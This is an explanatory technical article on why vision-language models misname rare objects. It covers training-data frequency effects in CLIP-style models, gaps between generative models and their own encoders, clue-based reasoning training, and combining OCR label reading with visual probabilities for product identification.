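Developers can't rely on one dataset to fill the gaps in another, because the same concepts tend to be rare in both. Udandarao and colleagues compared four collections and found that the correlations between their concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the counts rise and fall together perfectly. Combining such collections therefore adds far more pictures of dogs than of night snakes.

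Deliberately balancing the training data helps less than one would expect, because limiting the number of pictures of common things doesn't add pictures of rare things when the web has few. MetaCLIP's developers, who were building a later version of CLIP, searched web captions for 500,000 phrases and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each. Parashar and colleagues found an average of about 1,200 pictures per phrase, but over half the phrases had fewer than 50, including "Gyromitra", a fungus, and "poke bonnet", a hat.

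Some common objects also exceeded the cap. "Sneaker" and "running shoes" counted as separate phrases, so shoes could be included under both, and pictures found by searching for "keyboard" often also show a mouse and a computer.

### How a similar name wins

If a name occurs in only 50 captions, contrastive training moves the name's vector towards matching pictures just 50 times in each pass through the data, and those pictures may show the object from only a few angles. The vector therefore ends up only roughly aligned with pictures of the object.

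Whether this causes an error depends on the other names on the list, and rarity does most harm when an object has a lookalike. Suppose a model compares a picture of a night snake with two names, and the similarities are 0.26 for "night snake" and 0.28 for "king snake". With CLIP's scale of 100, king snake gets 88% and night snake 12%. If more training had raised the similarity for "night snake" to 0.29, it would get 73%. But if the only alternative were "suspension bridge", at 0.12, a similarity of 0.26 would be enough for the model to choose "night snake".

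Results from Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, fit this account. They studied where CLIP models place the classes that the models fail to recognise. Models trained on 12 to 15 million image-text pairs hardly separated those classes from any others. Models trained on 400 million or more pairs separated them well from most classes and confused them only with a few close neighbours.

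Some classes that were very rare in the training data were still recognised well. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appeared fewer than ten times in the captions of YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that collection reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" each had one matching caption, but the model's accuracy was 72% on the first and 6% on the second. This may be because few things look like a potter's wheel, whereas the retriever is one of over a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

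The name a model chooses need not be a common one, however. Wen and colleagues counted how often CLIP models chose each ImageNet class and found almost no relation to the class's frequency in training. Ordinary classifiers, which are trained on a fixed list of classes, do favour common ones. This is partly because they compare every picture with all 1,000 classes at every training step, so rare classes always compete with common ones. A contrastive model such as CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch. In one experiment, a batch of 1,024 pairs covered about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so many common classes were absent whenever a rare one came up. When the researchers trained a fixed classifier with a random subset of its classes at each step, its preference for common classes shrank markedly.

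So for contrastive models, rarity weakens the match between an object and its correct name, but there is little sign that these models generally favour familiar names. They may mistake a local cola for Coca-Cola because the bottles look alike, not because Coca-Cola is famous.

### Is rarity really the cause?

The straight line compares different concepts. It shows that models recognise eggnog, which has few training examples, less well than coffee, which has many, but this doesn't mean that adding pictures of eggnog would close the gap. Testing that requires changing the number of examples of a class while keeping the class the same.

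Wen and colleagues took about 450,000 ImageNet pictures with captions from Flickr, cut the rarest classes to one example or none, and trained CLIP models from scratch. The models failed on those classes. But a model did much better on them when it reused the text network of a CLIP model trained on far more data. That network had already learned from other pictures and captions how each class name relates to similar ones. So a shortage of examples causes errors, but knowledge learned from other data can make up for some of it.

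Another test is to change an object's name but keep the picture the same. Parashar and colleagues found that a model recognised some things better under a more common name. For example, it did better with "ATM" than with "cash machine", which is about a tenth as frequent in LAION. The object is equally hard to see under either name, so the difference must come from the name.

#### Some classes are harder anyway

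A model can fail on a class for reasons other than frequency, such as overlapping class names. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and no amount of training data would let a model tell them apart reliably. A test set of textures has both a "dotted" and a "polka-dotted" class. Parashar and colleagues found the usual link between frequency and accuracy on most of their test sets but little of it on the textures, which they attribute to overlapping names.

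The link is also stronger for some subjects than for others. In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, Wen and colleagues found only a weak relation between frequency and accuracy on most test sets, including ImageNet. The relation was stronger for birds and flowers, whose classes are scarce on the web and similar to one another. On ImageNet, the models were still less accurate on rare classes on average, but they recognised many rare classes well.

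#### The counts contain errors

RAM++ is a trained model too, so it may miss the same rare objects that CLIP misnames. A concept that is hard to recognise would then get both a low count and a low accuracy, and frequency would look more important than it is. Udandarao and colleagues set RAM++ to accept only confident matches, which reduced false matches but made misses more likely.

The results show that the count missed some examples. The larger LAION-400M model scored 60.4% on concepts with no matching examples, slightly more than on those with one to ten. Some of the concepts with a count of zero must have been in the training data under another name, or in pictures that the tagger failed to recognise. The zero counts are more believable for CC-3M, where the model scored 4.3% on such concepts.

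These misses can't explain the whole trend, because it also appeared when the researchers counted captions without the tagger. Parashar and colleagues, who never used a tagger, found it too. The counts are least reliable at the bottom of the range, though, so the difference between a concept with three examples and one with none may not mean much.

Accuracy also dipped for the most frequent concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M. Udandarao and colleagues suspect this is partly because words such as "watch", "park" and "bear" are ambiguous.

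#### Larger models narrow the gap, but not always

Models that score higher on ImageNet tend to have a smaller gap between that score and their score on *Let It Wag!*, a test of rare concepts. Among the most capable models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on *Let It Wag!*. For models trained on LAION-2B, the gap shrank from 24.8 points at 151 million parameters to 16.6 points at 2.5 billion.

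Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 80% on ImageNet has less room to improve there, especially when some of the labels are wrong. In the frequency table, however, the larger LAION-400M model beat the smaller one by 6.8 points on concepts with one to ten examples and by a similar 5.9 points on those with 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose with frequency at almost the same rate in both models. Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects this rate in general.

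### What happens with ten times the data

If the trend predicted the effect of collecting more data, a dataset ten times as large would raise the score for every concept by about the same number of points. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion image-text pairs and on the full collection of 100 billion, in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so training went through the 1-billion-pair sample 100 times and the full collection once.

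For the largest model design, going from 1 to 10 billion image-text pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.0 points, but going from 10 to 100 billion raised it by only 0.7. On a test of landmarks, the gains were 8.0 and 1.3 points. At this size, new pictures of common things improve accuracy little more than repeats of old ones. The rise in accuracy from rare to common concepts therefore doesn't predict how much a developer gains by collecting more data of every kind.

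The last tenfold increase, from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, helped more with some scarcer material. On Dollar Street, a collection of pictures from homes around the world, a medium-sized model's accuracy at identifying the country where a photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. But the largest model improved by only 1.2 points at naming the household goods in the pictures.

Wang and colleagues also found that filtering the data for quality with a CLIP model disproportionately removed material from less represented cultures. But filtering doesn't harm recognition of every kind of rare concept. A model trained on heavily filtered data has the smallest gap on *Let It Wag!*, at 11.5 points. The rare concepts in that test are mostly species and aircraft with English names, which a filter may treat differently from household goods in Burkina Faso.

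### Rare objects in company

The counts so far are for single objects, but photographs usually show several. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested how well CLIP models match photographs with their captions when the objects shown had each appeared in training, but never together.

They did nearly as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Success depended on how often each object had appeared, which the researchers summarised with a geometric mean:

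$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If one object has a million training examples and another has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, but the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rare object lowers the geometric mean sharply, and it limits recognition of the whole scene in the same way. The relation between training frequency and recognition was roughly linear for most models, but it flattened for the best ones as they approached a perfect score.

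*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that company does matter. The researchers generated pictures of an ImageNet object beside a second object and measured how strongly the two names go together in training captions, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with a measure of how much more often two names occur together than chance would predict, given how common each name is by itself. Accuracy was 18 points higher for the most familiar pairings than for the least familiar.

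Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs and, in their main results, counted a match as correct if it was in the top ten. The other study used generated pictures, which may contain odder pairings than real photographs do, and its 18-point gap counts only the model's first answer. But accuracy in that study also rose with the familiarity of the pairing when any of the top five answers counted, so stricter scoring can't be the whole explanation.

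### Does the same hold for generative VLMs?

The evidence here is more limited because the leading models' training data are private. Wen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that generative models may depend more than contrastive ones on how often something appears in the training data, since language models are known to be worse at answering questions about rarely mentioned facts.

Work on language models supports part of that idea. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for some kinds of fact, a single simple calculation on the model's internal vectors leads from one term to the other, such as from a country to its capital. These links formed mainly when the two terms had often occurred together in training. A product's appearance and its name might also need to occur together often, but the study used only text.

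*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tests generative VLMs directly, using word counts from Google Books to estimate how often each emotion appears in the unavailable training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL did worse on emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness. However, the test covers only eleven emotions, and contempt may simply be harder to see in a face than happiness. The rarity check in *WorldVQA* suggests the same pattern for objects, but it also relies on word counts.

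Generative VLMs sometimes mistake one thing for a similar one. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examined 100 pictures that Pixtral-12B, an open model from Mistral, had failed to identify. In one case, the model named the liner SS Monterey as the RMS Mauretania, a more famous ship. In another, it answered "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin, which is too general but not a confusion with another town. The paper didn't count how often either ship appears in the training data, so the Mauretania's fame is a plausible but unproven reason for the mistake.

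## Does the model fail to see the object, or fail to recall its name?

Either can happen, and there is also a third possibility. When a generative VLM calls the local bottler's cola "Coca-Cola", the error may come from any of three points:

- The model may not see the difference. The vision encoder turns both bottles into nearly the same vectors, so the rest of the model has nothing to tell them apart by.
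- It may lack the link to the name. The vectors differ, but training never connected this kind of picture with the bottler's name.
- It may overlook the detail that matters. The model can produce the name, but its reasoning dwells on the red label and passes over an unusual cap that only this bottler uses.

A better encoder helps when the model can't distinguish the object from similar ones, more pictures paired with names help when it hasn't learned which name goes with the object, and better reasoning helps when it overlooks a detail. The wrong answer looks the same in every case, so researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors or change its input to find out which remedy applies.

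### Generative models did worse than their own encoders

Much of the evidence for a missing link between image and name goes back to *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024), which compared ten generative VLMs with contrastive models. One of the VLMs, LLaVA-1.5, uses a version of CLIP as its vision encoder. That CLIP model alone picked the right ImageNet name for 74.8% of pictures, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave the right name for 22.8%. LLaVA-1.5 had to answer without a list of names because all 1,000 did not fit in its prompt. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, where both models had the list, CLIP scored 76.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 10.2%.

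Scoring accounted for some of this, since an answer counted only if it contained the exact class name. The researchers therefore computed the probability LLaVA gave to each of the 1,000 names and took the highest, which raised its ImageNet score to 35.3%. A language model also finds some names likely whatever the picture shows. To correct for that, they ranked the names by

$$t\,p(\text{name} \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) + (1-t)\,p(\text{name} \mid \text{prompt})$$

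When $t$ is above 1, the second term is negative, so it lowers the score of names that are likely even without the picture. The best result was 47.6%, still 27 points below the encoder's.

Most of the information captured by CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, is still present after passing through the language model, just before LLaVA writes its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. Using the average of the vectors in LLaVA's last layer, the probe named 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The same kind of classifier scored 85.2% on CLIP's own vectors.

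They then trained only the projector, the small network between the encoder and language model, to produce the class names, and LLaVA's score rose to 85.7%. Training on captions that mentioned the name worked almost as well as training on labels alone. On the flowers, captions brought LLaVA to 92.0% and labels to 97.6%.

LLaVA had lacked training on those names. It scored 82.7% on ImageNet classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on those that occurred fewer than 10 times. The encoder's accuracy showed no relation to these counts, and LLaVA's stopped depending on them after it was trained on ImageNet. This dependence on LLaVA's training data is separate from the log-linear trend in contrastive models, which concerns the encoder's training data. An object can be common in the hundreds of millions of pictures CLIP was trained on but almost absent from the much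 smaller set used to train LLaVA to talk about pictures.

The gap between 82.7% and 3.0% is probably exaggerated, though. If people rarely use a class's official name, exact matching gives the class both a low count and a low score, whether or not the model recognizes the object.

Contrastive models show little sign of failing to link common objects to their names. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) had SigLIP 2 classify ImageNet pictures either by the closest class name or by the closest labelled pictures. Accuracy was 85.1% with names and 86.6% with pictures. On the subset with reliable labels, both methods were about 93% accurate.

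### More training narrowed the gap

In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) repeated the comparison with 15 VLMs on images from ImageNet and of flowers, pets and food. Each question offered the right name and the four others that another contrastive model rated most similar to the picture. Molmo averaged 68.4%, compared with 86.7% for its encoder. Qwen2-VL averaged 87.9%, only 4.6 points below its encoder.

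To see what made the difference, the researchers rebuilt LLaVA and changed one part at a time. The table shows average scores (%) on these naming questions and on general questions about pictures.

| Version of the model | Naming | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Projector trained on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Newer language model | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Better vision encoder | 68.0 | 49.5 |
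| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4 | 49.9 |

The better encoder added 5.0 points to naming, and letting the language model learn from the captions added 5.4. The same model's features were therefore too coarse, and it had too few links from them to names. Neither change helped much on the general questions, so a benchmark of such questions could easily miss both problems.

Qwen2-VL remained well ahead of the best rebuilt version. Its training used 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as many as the rebuilt models' caption training. Ghosh and colleagues think this explains most of the remaining difference, but they lacked the resources to test it.

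### When the features are at fault

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare what a model's visual features contain with what the model can say, across several kinds of object. They trained probes on the features and asked the models multiple-choice questions. These are the results for Qwen3-VL, in per cent.

| Pictures | Probe on the features | Multiple choice |
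|---|---|---|
| Aircraft seen from above | 96.0 | 71.3 |
| Skin conditions | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Dog breeds | 77.3 | 96.3 |
| Ordinary photographs of aircraft | 55.7 | 92.3 |

Image features clearly distinguish types of aircraft seen from above, but the model still has trouble naming them. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such pictures and terms in training data. Further training on specialised pictures raised the scores substantially, which fits that explanation.

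They also conclude that weak features are the main limit for dogs and ordinary aircraft, where the probe did worse. The table doesn't establish this, because the probe chose among all the classes, while the questions offered only some. Better evidence comes from the ordinary aircraft photographs, on which a recogniser built for fine distinctions scored 95.4% and a linear classifier on VLM features scored 78.9%. The photographs therefore contain differences that the VLM features either lack or hold in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

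Some detail also disappears between the encoder and the language model. A probe could name 79.8% of bird pictures from LLaVA's encoder features, but only 73.2% after the projector had converted them. Yu et al. suspect that vague captions are partly to blame. If the caption for a black-footed albatross says only "a bird", training doesn't push the projector to preserve the details that distinguish the species. Retraining the projector with species names raised the figure to 75.1%. Too few specific names in training can therefore damage the features, as well as leave the language model without a link between the features and the name.

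In the bird tests, LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions correctly almost 90% of the time for some species and about 30% for others, which is worse than guessing. After training on equal numbers of pictures of each species, it did consistently well on all of them. For these birds, uneven training explains the gap better than any inherent difficulty in recognising rare species.

### Objects for which the model has no name

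Probes are limited as evidence because they learn from labelled pictures. A high score shows that the features are good enough to learn from when labels are available, but it doesn't show that the model could have used them unaided. Nobody can train a probe for a product that has no labelled pictures, either.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, avoided this by comparing the model's internal vectors directly, with no training. They drew random closed curves that have no name, marked one in a first picture and asked the model which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. The smallest Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, answered correctly 29.0% of the time, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Choosing the shape whose vectors were most similar to those of the marked shape was correct 74.2% of the time at the layer where this worked best. The model answered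 correctly 97.3% of the time on circles, stars and other familiar shapes when it reasoned step by step.

The researchers then taught the model a made-up name for each curve. Names such as "0QK2Z2" raised its matching score to 62.8%, and everyday words such as "cup" raised it to 86.0%. The names don't describe the shapes, but they let the model compare the curves in words. Training the model directly on matching, without names, also worked, and it scored 98.7% on curves it had never seen.

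Reasoning in words could reduce accuracy when the model had no name for a shape. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched 57.1% of the unnamed curves when it answered immediately but only 37.7% when it reasoned first, because it described the shapes badly and then relied on the descriptions. A shop that asks a model whether two unfamiliar packets are the same product may run into this problem, although real packets have colours and text that the curves lacked.

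### When the reasoning misses a clue

These studies mostly used models that answer immediately or almost immediately. Min and colleagues, whose example of the Saint Peter painting appeared earlier, studied four that reason at length: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used ViQuAE, a test of 1,257 questions about things shown in pictures, such as when a certain tower was built. To answer that question, a model has to identify the tower and then recall the date.

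A language model read each wrong answer together with its reasoning and attributed 76.3% of the errors, on average, to misidentifying the object. When given the object's name instead of the picture, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions they had missed for this reason. Supplying the name would therefore have fixed roughly 65% of all the errors.

This shows that the models had learned the facts but had not connected them to the picture. It doesn't show why, because supplying the name compensates equally well for poor visual features, a missing link between those features and the name, and an overlooked detail. Supplying the name would also help little with an object that the training text never mentioned, such as an obscure local cola.

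A model can also identify an object correctly and then get a fact about it wrong. In *Too Late to Recall*, 14 VLMs answered questions about things they had already identified, and 11 did worse when given the picture than the matching language model did when given the name. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, scored 28% from pictures, while its language model scored 44% from names. In the LLaVA models, the object's identity emerged only in the middle and late layers, after the early layers that normally look up facts. This failure comes after naming, so it belongs with the errors outside the 76.3%.

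#### Adding a clue to the reasoning

To find out what makes reasoning succeed, Min and colleagues asked models to name things in pictures from ViQuAE and from PopVQA, a collection of well-known people, landmarks, logos and paintings. For each picture, a stronger model that had the answer proposed distinctive details. The researchers kept a detail only if it was visible, did not reveal the name and let another model infer the name without the picture.

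One experiment used questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. For each question, the researchers cut off the reasoning in a failed attempt just before the first wrong guess, inserted a sentence, and let the model continue eight times. A sentence giving a distinctive clue raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. When they inserted the sentence after the wrong guess, the clue still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, but the description made no real difference (−0.7 points).

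#### Training models to look for clues

ClueRL, the training method that Min and colleagues built on this result, rewards a model for mentioning such clues. It extends a standard method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times, here eight. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which GRPO turns into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

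Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. ClueRL computes a second advantage, $\hat{A}^c_i$, in the same way from whether the reasoning states a clue. It adds this only to the tokens that state the clue:

$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \lambda\,\frac{\bar{L}}{|S_i|}\,\hat{A}^c_i$$

Here $|S_i|$ is the number of those tokens, $\bar{L}$ is the average length of an answer, and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 0.7 for the smaller of the two trained models.

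Suppose that four of the eight answers are right and four state the clue, so each advantage is either 1 or −1. Answers average 2,000 tokens, and the clue takes 40. In a wrong answer that states the clue, most tokens get −1, but the clue's tokens get $-1 + 0.7 \times (2000/40) = 34$. The model therefore learns to avoid the wrong answer but still state the clue. Spreading the clue's reward over the whole answer removed the benefit.

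On *WorldVQA*, the naming test without readable text, training with the clue reward raised accuracy only slightly, from 17.5% to 19.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 20.5% to 22.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Ordinary GRPO on the same data gave 18.3% and 21.1%, so the clue reward contributed about one percentage point. None of the things in the tests appeared in the training pictures, and the vision encoder stayed fixed, so the improvement must come mainly from the models making better use of what they could already see and name.

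### Does the clue experiment apply to rare objects?

Min and colleagues argue that a model that sometimes names a thing correctly must have the necessary knowledge, so its failures come from its reasoning. That is reasonable for many of their questions, but a right answer can also be a lucky guess. A model that picks at random among eight saints has a 66% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts ($1 - (7/8)^8$), and one right answer would be enough to count the question as one the model knows how to answer.

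The clues may also have helped because each inserted sentence identified a detail as well as directing the model to it. In one satellite picture of the Dead Sea, the base model mistook the correct clue, a set of evaporation ponds at the southern end of the lake, for a channel system and answered "Sea of Galilee." Its error was therefore at least partly one of perception.

The larger limitation is that the questions exclude everything a model got wrong eight times out of eight. This removes the objects it never learned, along with any it knows but always misses. The 13.3 points therefore apply to well-known things that a model recognises unreliably. They don't show how much a clue would help with a night snake or a new biscuit, where the model may have no name to recall.

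The *WorldVQA* results suggest that clues help with only a minority of rare objects. The researchers found a usable clue in 30.4% of the pictures. With ClueRL, Qwen3.5-4B gained 2.3 points on those pictures and 1.0 on the rest. Because there were more than twice as many pictures without a known clue, they accounted for about half of the total gain. Moving from the 4-billion to the 9-billion-parameter model added 3.0 points, twice as much as ClueRL did. After ClueRL, the smaller model still failed on 81% of the questions. Moonshot's explanation, that models know too little about rare things, remains plausible for most of these failures.

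### Sorting errors one at a time

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, proposed a series of checks to find out what went wrong with a particular picture, which a developer can't learn from averages. After the model gave a wrong answer, they named the correct object and asked whether the picture showed it, then asked the same about three wrong objects. A model that answered all four questions correctly counted as recognising the object.

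One model placed a pale tussock moth on the east coast of North America, although the species comes from Europe and Asia. It accepted the moth's name, so the researchers looked for the error in its factual knowledge. Another question used a picture of the Mukden Palace in Shenyang. The model rejected that name and identified the building as the Forbidden City, which made it a recognition error. The researchers also created examples in which image quality was to blame, by blurring and compressing pictures a model could recognise until it no longer could.

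Like a multiple-choice test with random alternatives, the recognition check can be too easy, because Vo and colleagues chose the wrong names at random from the same broad group, such as the name of another mammal for a mammal. A model shown a local bottler's cola could pass by accepting the correct name and rejecting the names of three unrelated soft drinks, yet still write "Coca-Cola" when asked to name the drink without suggestions.

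## How does reading a label correct a wrong visual guess?

If the local bottler's name faces the camera, a generative VLM can copy the letters from the label into its answer instead of recalling the name. This helps when the model's visual features are too coarse to tell two red-labelled colas apart, or when the model doesn't link the bottle's appearance to its name.

Reading the label should help most with rare products. A new biscuit may appear in none of the training pictures, but the letters on its packet appear in a great many of them. The model can therefore name the biscuit by transcribing the packet and, if there is a catalogue, looking up the words. The label on a bottle of Coca-Cola adds less, because a model can usually name that bottle from its shape and colours. Label reading doesn't help with wildlife, such as a night snake, because animals have no labels.

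### Copying an unfamiliar name

Studies of how VLMs read suggest that each model processes all kinds of text by a common route. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared pictures containing text with copies in which they had painted the text out. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the layers where the internal vectors differed most between the two versions. Text in everyday scenes had its largest effect about halfway through the layers in Qwen3-VL, while the effect peaked in the first quarter in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5. Up to 72.9% of the variation in these differences lay along a single direction, and directions found with one dataset also worked on others.

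*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in its input to another. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the heads that matter for transcribing text overlap with heads that find and copy material in general. Training a model further for OCR mostly changed how strongly it used these heads, not which ones. A general copying mechanism should also work on a brand name the model has never seen, although the paper's conclusion is about transcription, not products.

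### From photograph to catalogue entry

A system that identifies products by their text has to find the text, read it, match it to a catalogue and combine the match with what the picture shows. Unitail-OCR, a test with 1,454 products and 10,000 photographs to identify, covers only the first three steps, according to *A Review of Recent Advances and Challenges in Grocery Label Detection*.

A text detector draws a box around each piece of writing it finds. In *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?*, Huang (2026) used the free tool EasyOCR on photographs of wine labels and kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Raising the cutoff removes more noise but may also discard a faint brand name.

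How accurately a product can be named from the text on its label depends a good deal on the settings used to read it. Ladwig, Lamm and Keuper (2023), in *Fine-Grained Product Classification on Leaflet Advertisements*, ran the OCR program Tesseract on supermarket advertisements in eight different ways, then trained a classifier to name the product from the text. Some runs assumed a different page layout, and others turned the picture grey or enlarged it fourfold. Single methods gave between 73.6% and 86.4% accuracy, but pooling the text from all eight gave 91.5%, even though the pooled text contained many duplicates. The extra passes took time, and reading the 33,280 training pictures one after another took almost 17 hours, or 1.8 seconds each.

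Newer systems can use a VLM to read the text. The system in *A Visual RAG Pipeline for Few Shot Fine Grained Product Classification* removes the product's picture from an advertisement, then has GPT-4o transcribe the remaining description without the prices.

#### Matching despite misread letters

A search for the exact name fails if the OCR software gets even one letter wrong. In the same study, Tesseract read "Diamant Gelierzucker", a German jam sugar, as "Diamanb Gellerzucker". Huang's method would tolerate such errors because it compares trigrams, which are runs of three characters, such as "gel" and "eli". "Gelierzucker" contains ten trigrams, and "Gellerzucker" shares seven of them. If all trigrams count equally, the cosine similarity of the two words is 0.7.

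Huang weighted the trigrams with TF-IDF, which gives less weight to those that occur in many catalogue entries. Trigrams from "Zucker", the German for sugar, would do little to distinguish one sugar from another, so most of the weight would fall on the brand name.

Another option is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. It is 1 for "Gelierzucker" and its misreading. Researchers also use edit distance to measure OCR errors, as in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025). An older system, in *Fine grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020), represents each word by which letters occur in which part of it, so a word with one wrong letter still has a representation similar to the original's.

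Such methods have few letters to match when a name is short. In the study by Garg and colleagues, one blind user's photograph shows a carton of Dawn Smooth 'n Juicy orange juice turned on its side. The four VLMs gave the brand as Dalin, Dairymen, Dair and something like "Dewon". "Dawn" and "Dalin" have no trigram in common. But three of the models transcribed "Smooth 'n Juicy" almost perfectly, so a lookup in a catalogue that contained the product would probably have found it from those words. The study had no such lookup, and all four answers counted as wrong.

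### Combining the label with the picture

Text alone may fit several products, and a misreading may fit the wrong one, so it makes sense to keep the visual evidence as well. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. Let $v$ stand for what the picture shows apart from the text, $t$ for the text that the system read, and $c$ for an entry in the catalogue. Then

$$P(c \mid v,t) = \frac{P(c \mid v)\,P(t \mid c)}{\sum_k P(k \mid v)\,P(t \mid k)}$$

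The system multiplies each product's visual probability by the likelihood of the text, which is the chance that the text reader would produce this text if the photograph showed that product. It then divides each result by the sum over all catalogue entries so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a picture model gives a famous cola 0.70, the local bottler's cola 0.05 and all other drinks together 0.25. The reader then produces a slightly garbled version of the local bottler's name. These invented likelihoods show the effect:

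| Brand | Visual probability | Likelihood of the text | Multiplied | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous brand | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 14% |
| Rare brand | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 | 61% |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 25% |

The picture favours the famous brand over the rare one by 14 to 1, but the text favours the rare brand by 60 to 1. Together they favour the rare brand by about 4 to 1.

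The same text can't correct every visual guess. If the picture model had given the famous brand 0.98 and the rare one 0.002, a ratio of 490 to 1, the famous brand would still be ahead by about 8 to 1 after the label is read. Softmax scores often have ratios this large, so if a system multiplies them without adjusting them first, the label may hardly ever change the answer. If the visual probability is zero, no text can raise it. The label also can't correct the guess when the system uses it only to reorder a shortlist that lacks the right product.

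#### A brand that is not in the catalogue

If the rare brand is removed from the catalogue, the visual probabilities become 74% for the famous brand and 26% for the others combined. After the same multiplication, the famous brand has 36% and the others 64%. If the others are five equally likely drinks, each has about 13%, so the system still answers with the famous brand.

Reading the label has lowered confidence in the wrong answer without producing the right one. More accurate reading would not help, because the rule can only move probability between names already on the list. A generative VLM without a catalogue avoids this problem by writing down whatever it reads, but it has nothing to check a misreading against, so it might well call the juice "Dalin".

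#### When the two kinds of evidence overlap

The rule assumes that, for any given product, the text that the reader produces doesn't depend on the other visual features:

$$P(t \mid c,v) = P(t \mid c)$$

Blur violates this assumption because it both changes how the picture looks and makes misreadings more likely. Likelihoods that a developer estimated from sharp photographs therefore give too much weight to text read from a blurred one.

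The assumption also fails if the picture model already responds to the lettering, as a contrastive model may. Suppose the 61% for the rare brand had come from such a model, which had already used the bottler's name on the label. Multiplying by the text likelihoods again would raise the figure to 96%, although the photograph contains no new evidence. The answer is still correct, but the confidence is too high, and the same error would inflate confidence in a misreading.

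Sharma, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Mechanical Search with Large Vision and Language Models*, derived a slightly different version, which multiplies each product's probability given the picture by its probability given the text. The two versions are equivalent only if all products are equally common to begin with, as they assumed. Otherwise, multiplying the two probabilities counts how common the product is twice, because each already includes it. If the famous brand is 20 times as common as the rare one, it gets an undeserved 20-fold advantage. Dividing each result by the product's overall frequency corrects this, and omitting that step hurts rare products most.

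### What happens when a system adds OCR

Sharma and colleagues were building a robot that looks for hidden items on shelves and has to identify the visible packages to guess what might be behind them. They photographed 100 pharmacy scenes and used ViLD, a detector that accepts a written list of names. Their list had 27 products, including toothpaste, fish oil and several painkillers. ViLD had trouble with products of the same kind, such as Advil and ibuprofen, so they ran OCR on each package, turned the text into a vector, compared it with the vectors of the product names and multiplied the result by ViLD's probabilities.

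ViLD alone ranked the right name first for 14.7% of objects, and adding OCR raised this to 45.0%. The right name was in the top five for 41.6% of objects without OCR and 69.5% with it. Mean average precision, a score that also requires the detector to locate the object accurately, rose from 2.4 to 28.9 out of 100.

These multiples are large partly because ViLD's accuracy without OCR was so low. Random guessing among 27 names would be right 3.7% of the time. Even with OCR, the system ranked a wrong name first for more than half of the objects. A current VLM would probably start with much higher accuracy and gain less from OCR.

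#### Leaflets with 832 products

Ladwig and colleagues tested pictures and text separately before combining them. They cut 41,600 advertisements out of European retailers' leaflets, 40 for training and 10 for testing for each of 832 products. For any one product, each retailer's advertisements went into either the training set or the test set, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising a retailer's layout.

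An image classifier named 92.5% of the test pictures correctly, and a text classifier named 91.5%. Combining their probabilities raised this to 96.4%, which cut the image classifier's errors by about half. The text classifier's probabilities were much lower than the image classifier's and would have had little influence on the result, so the researchers gave them extra weight.

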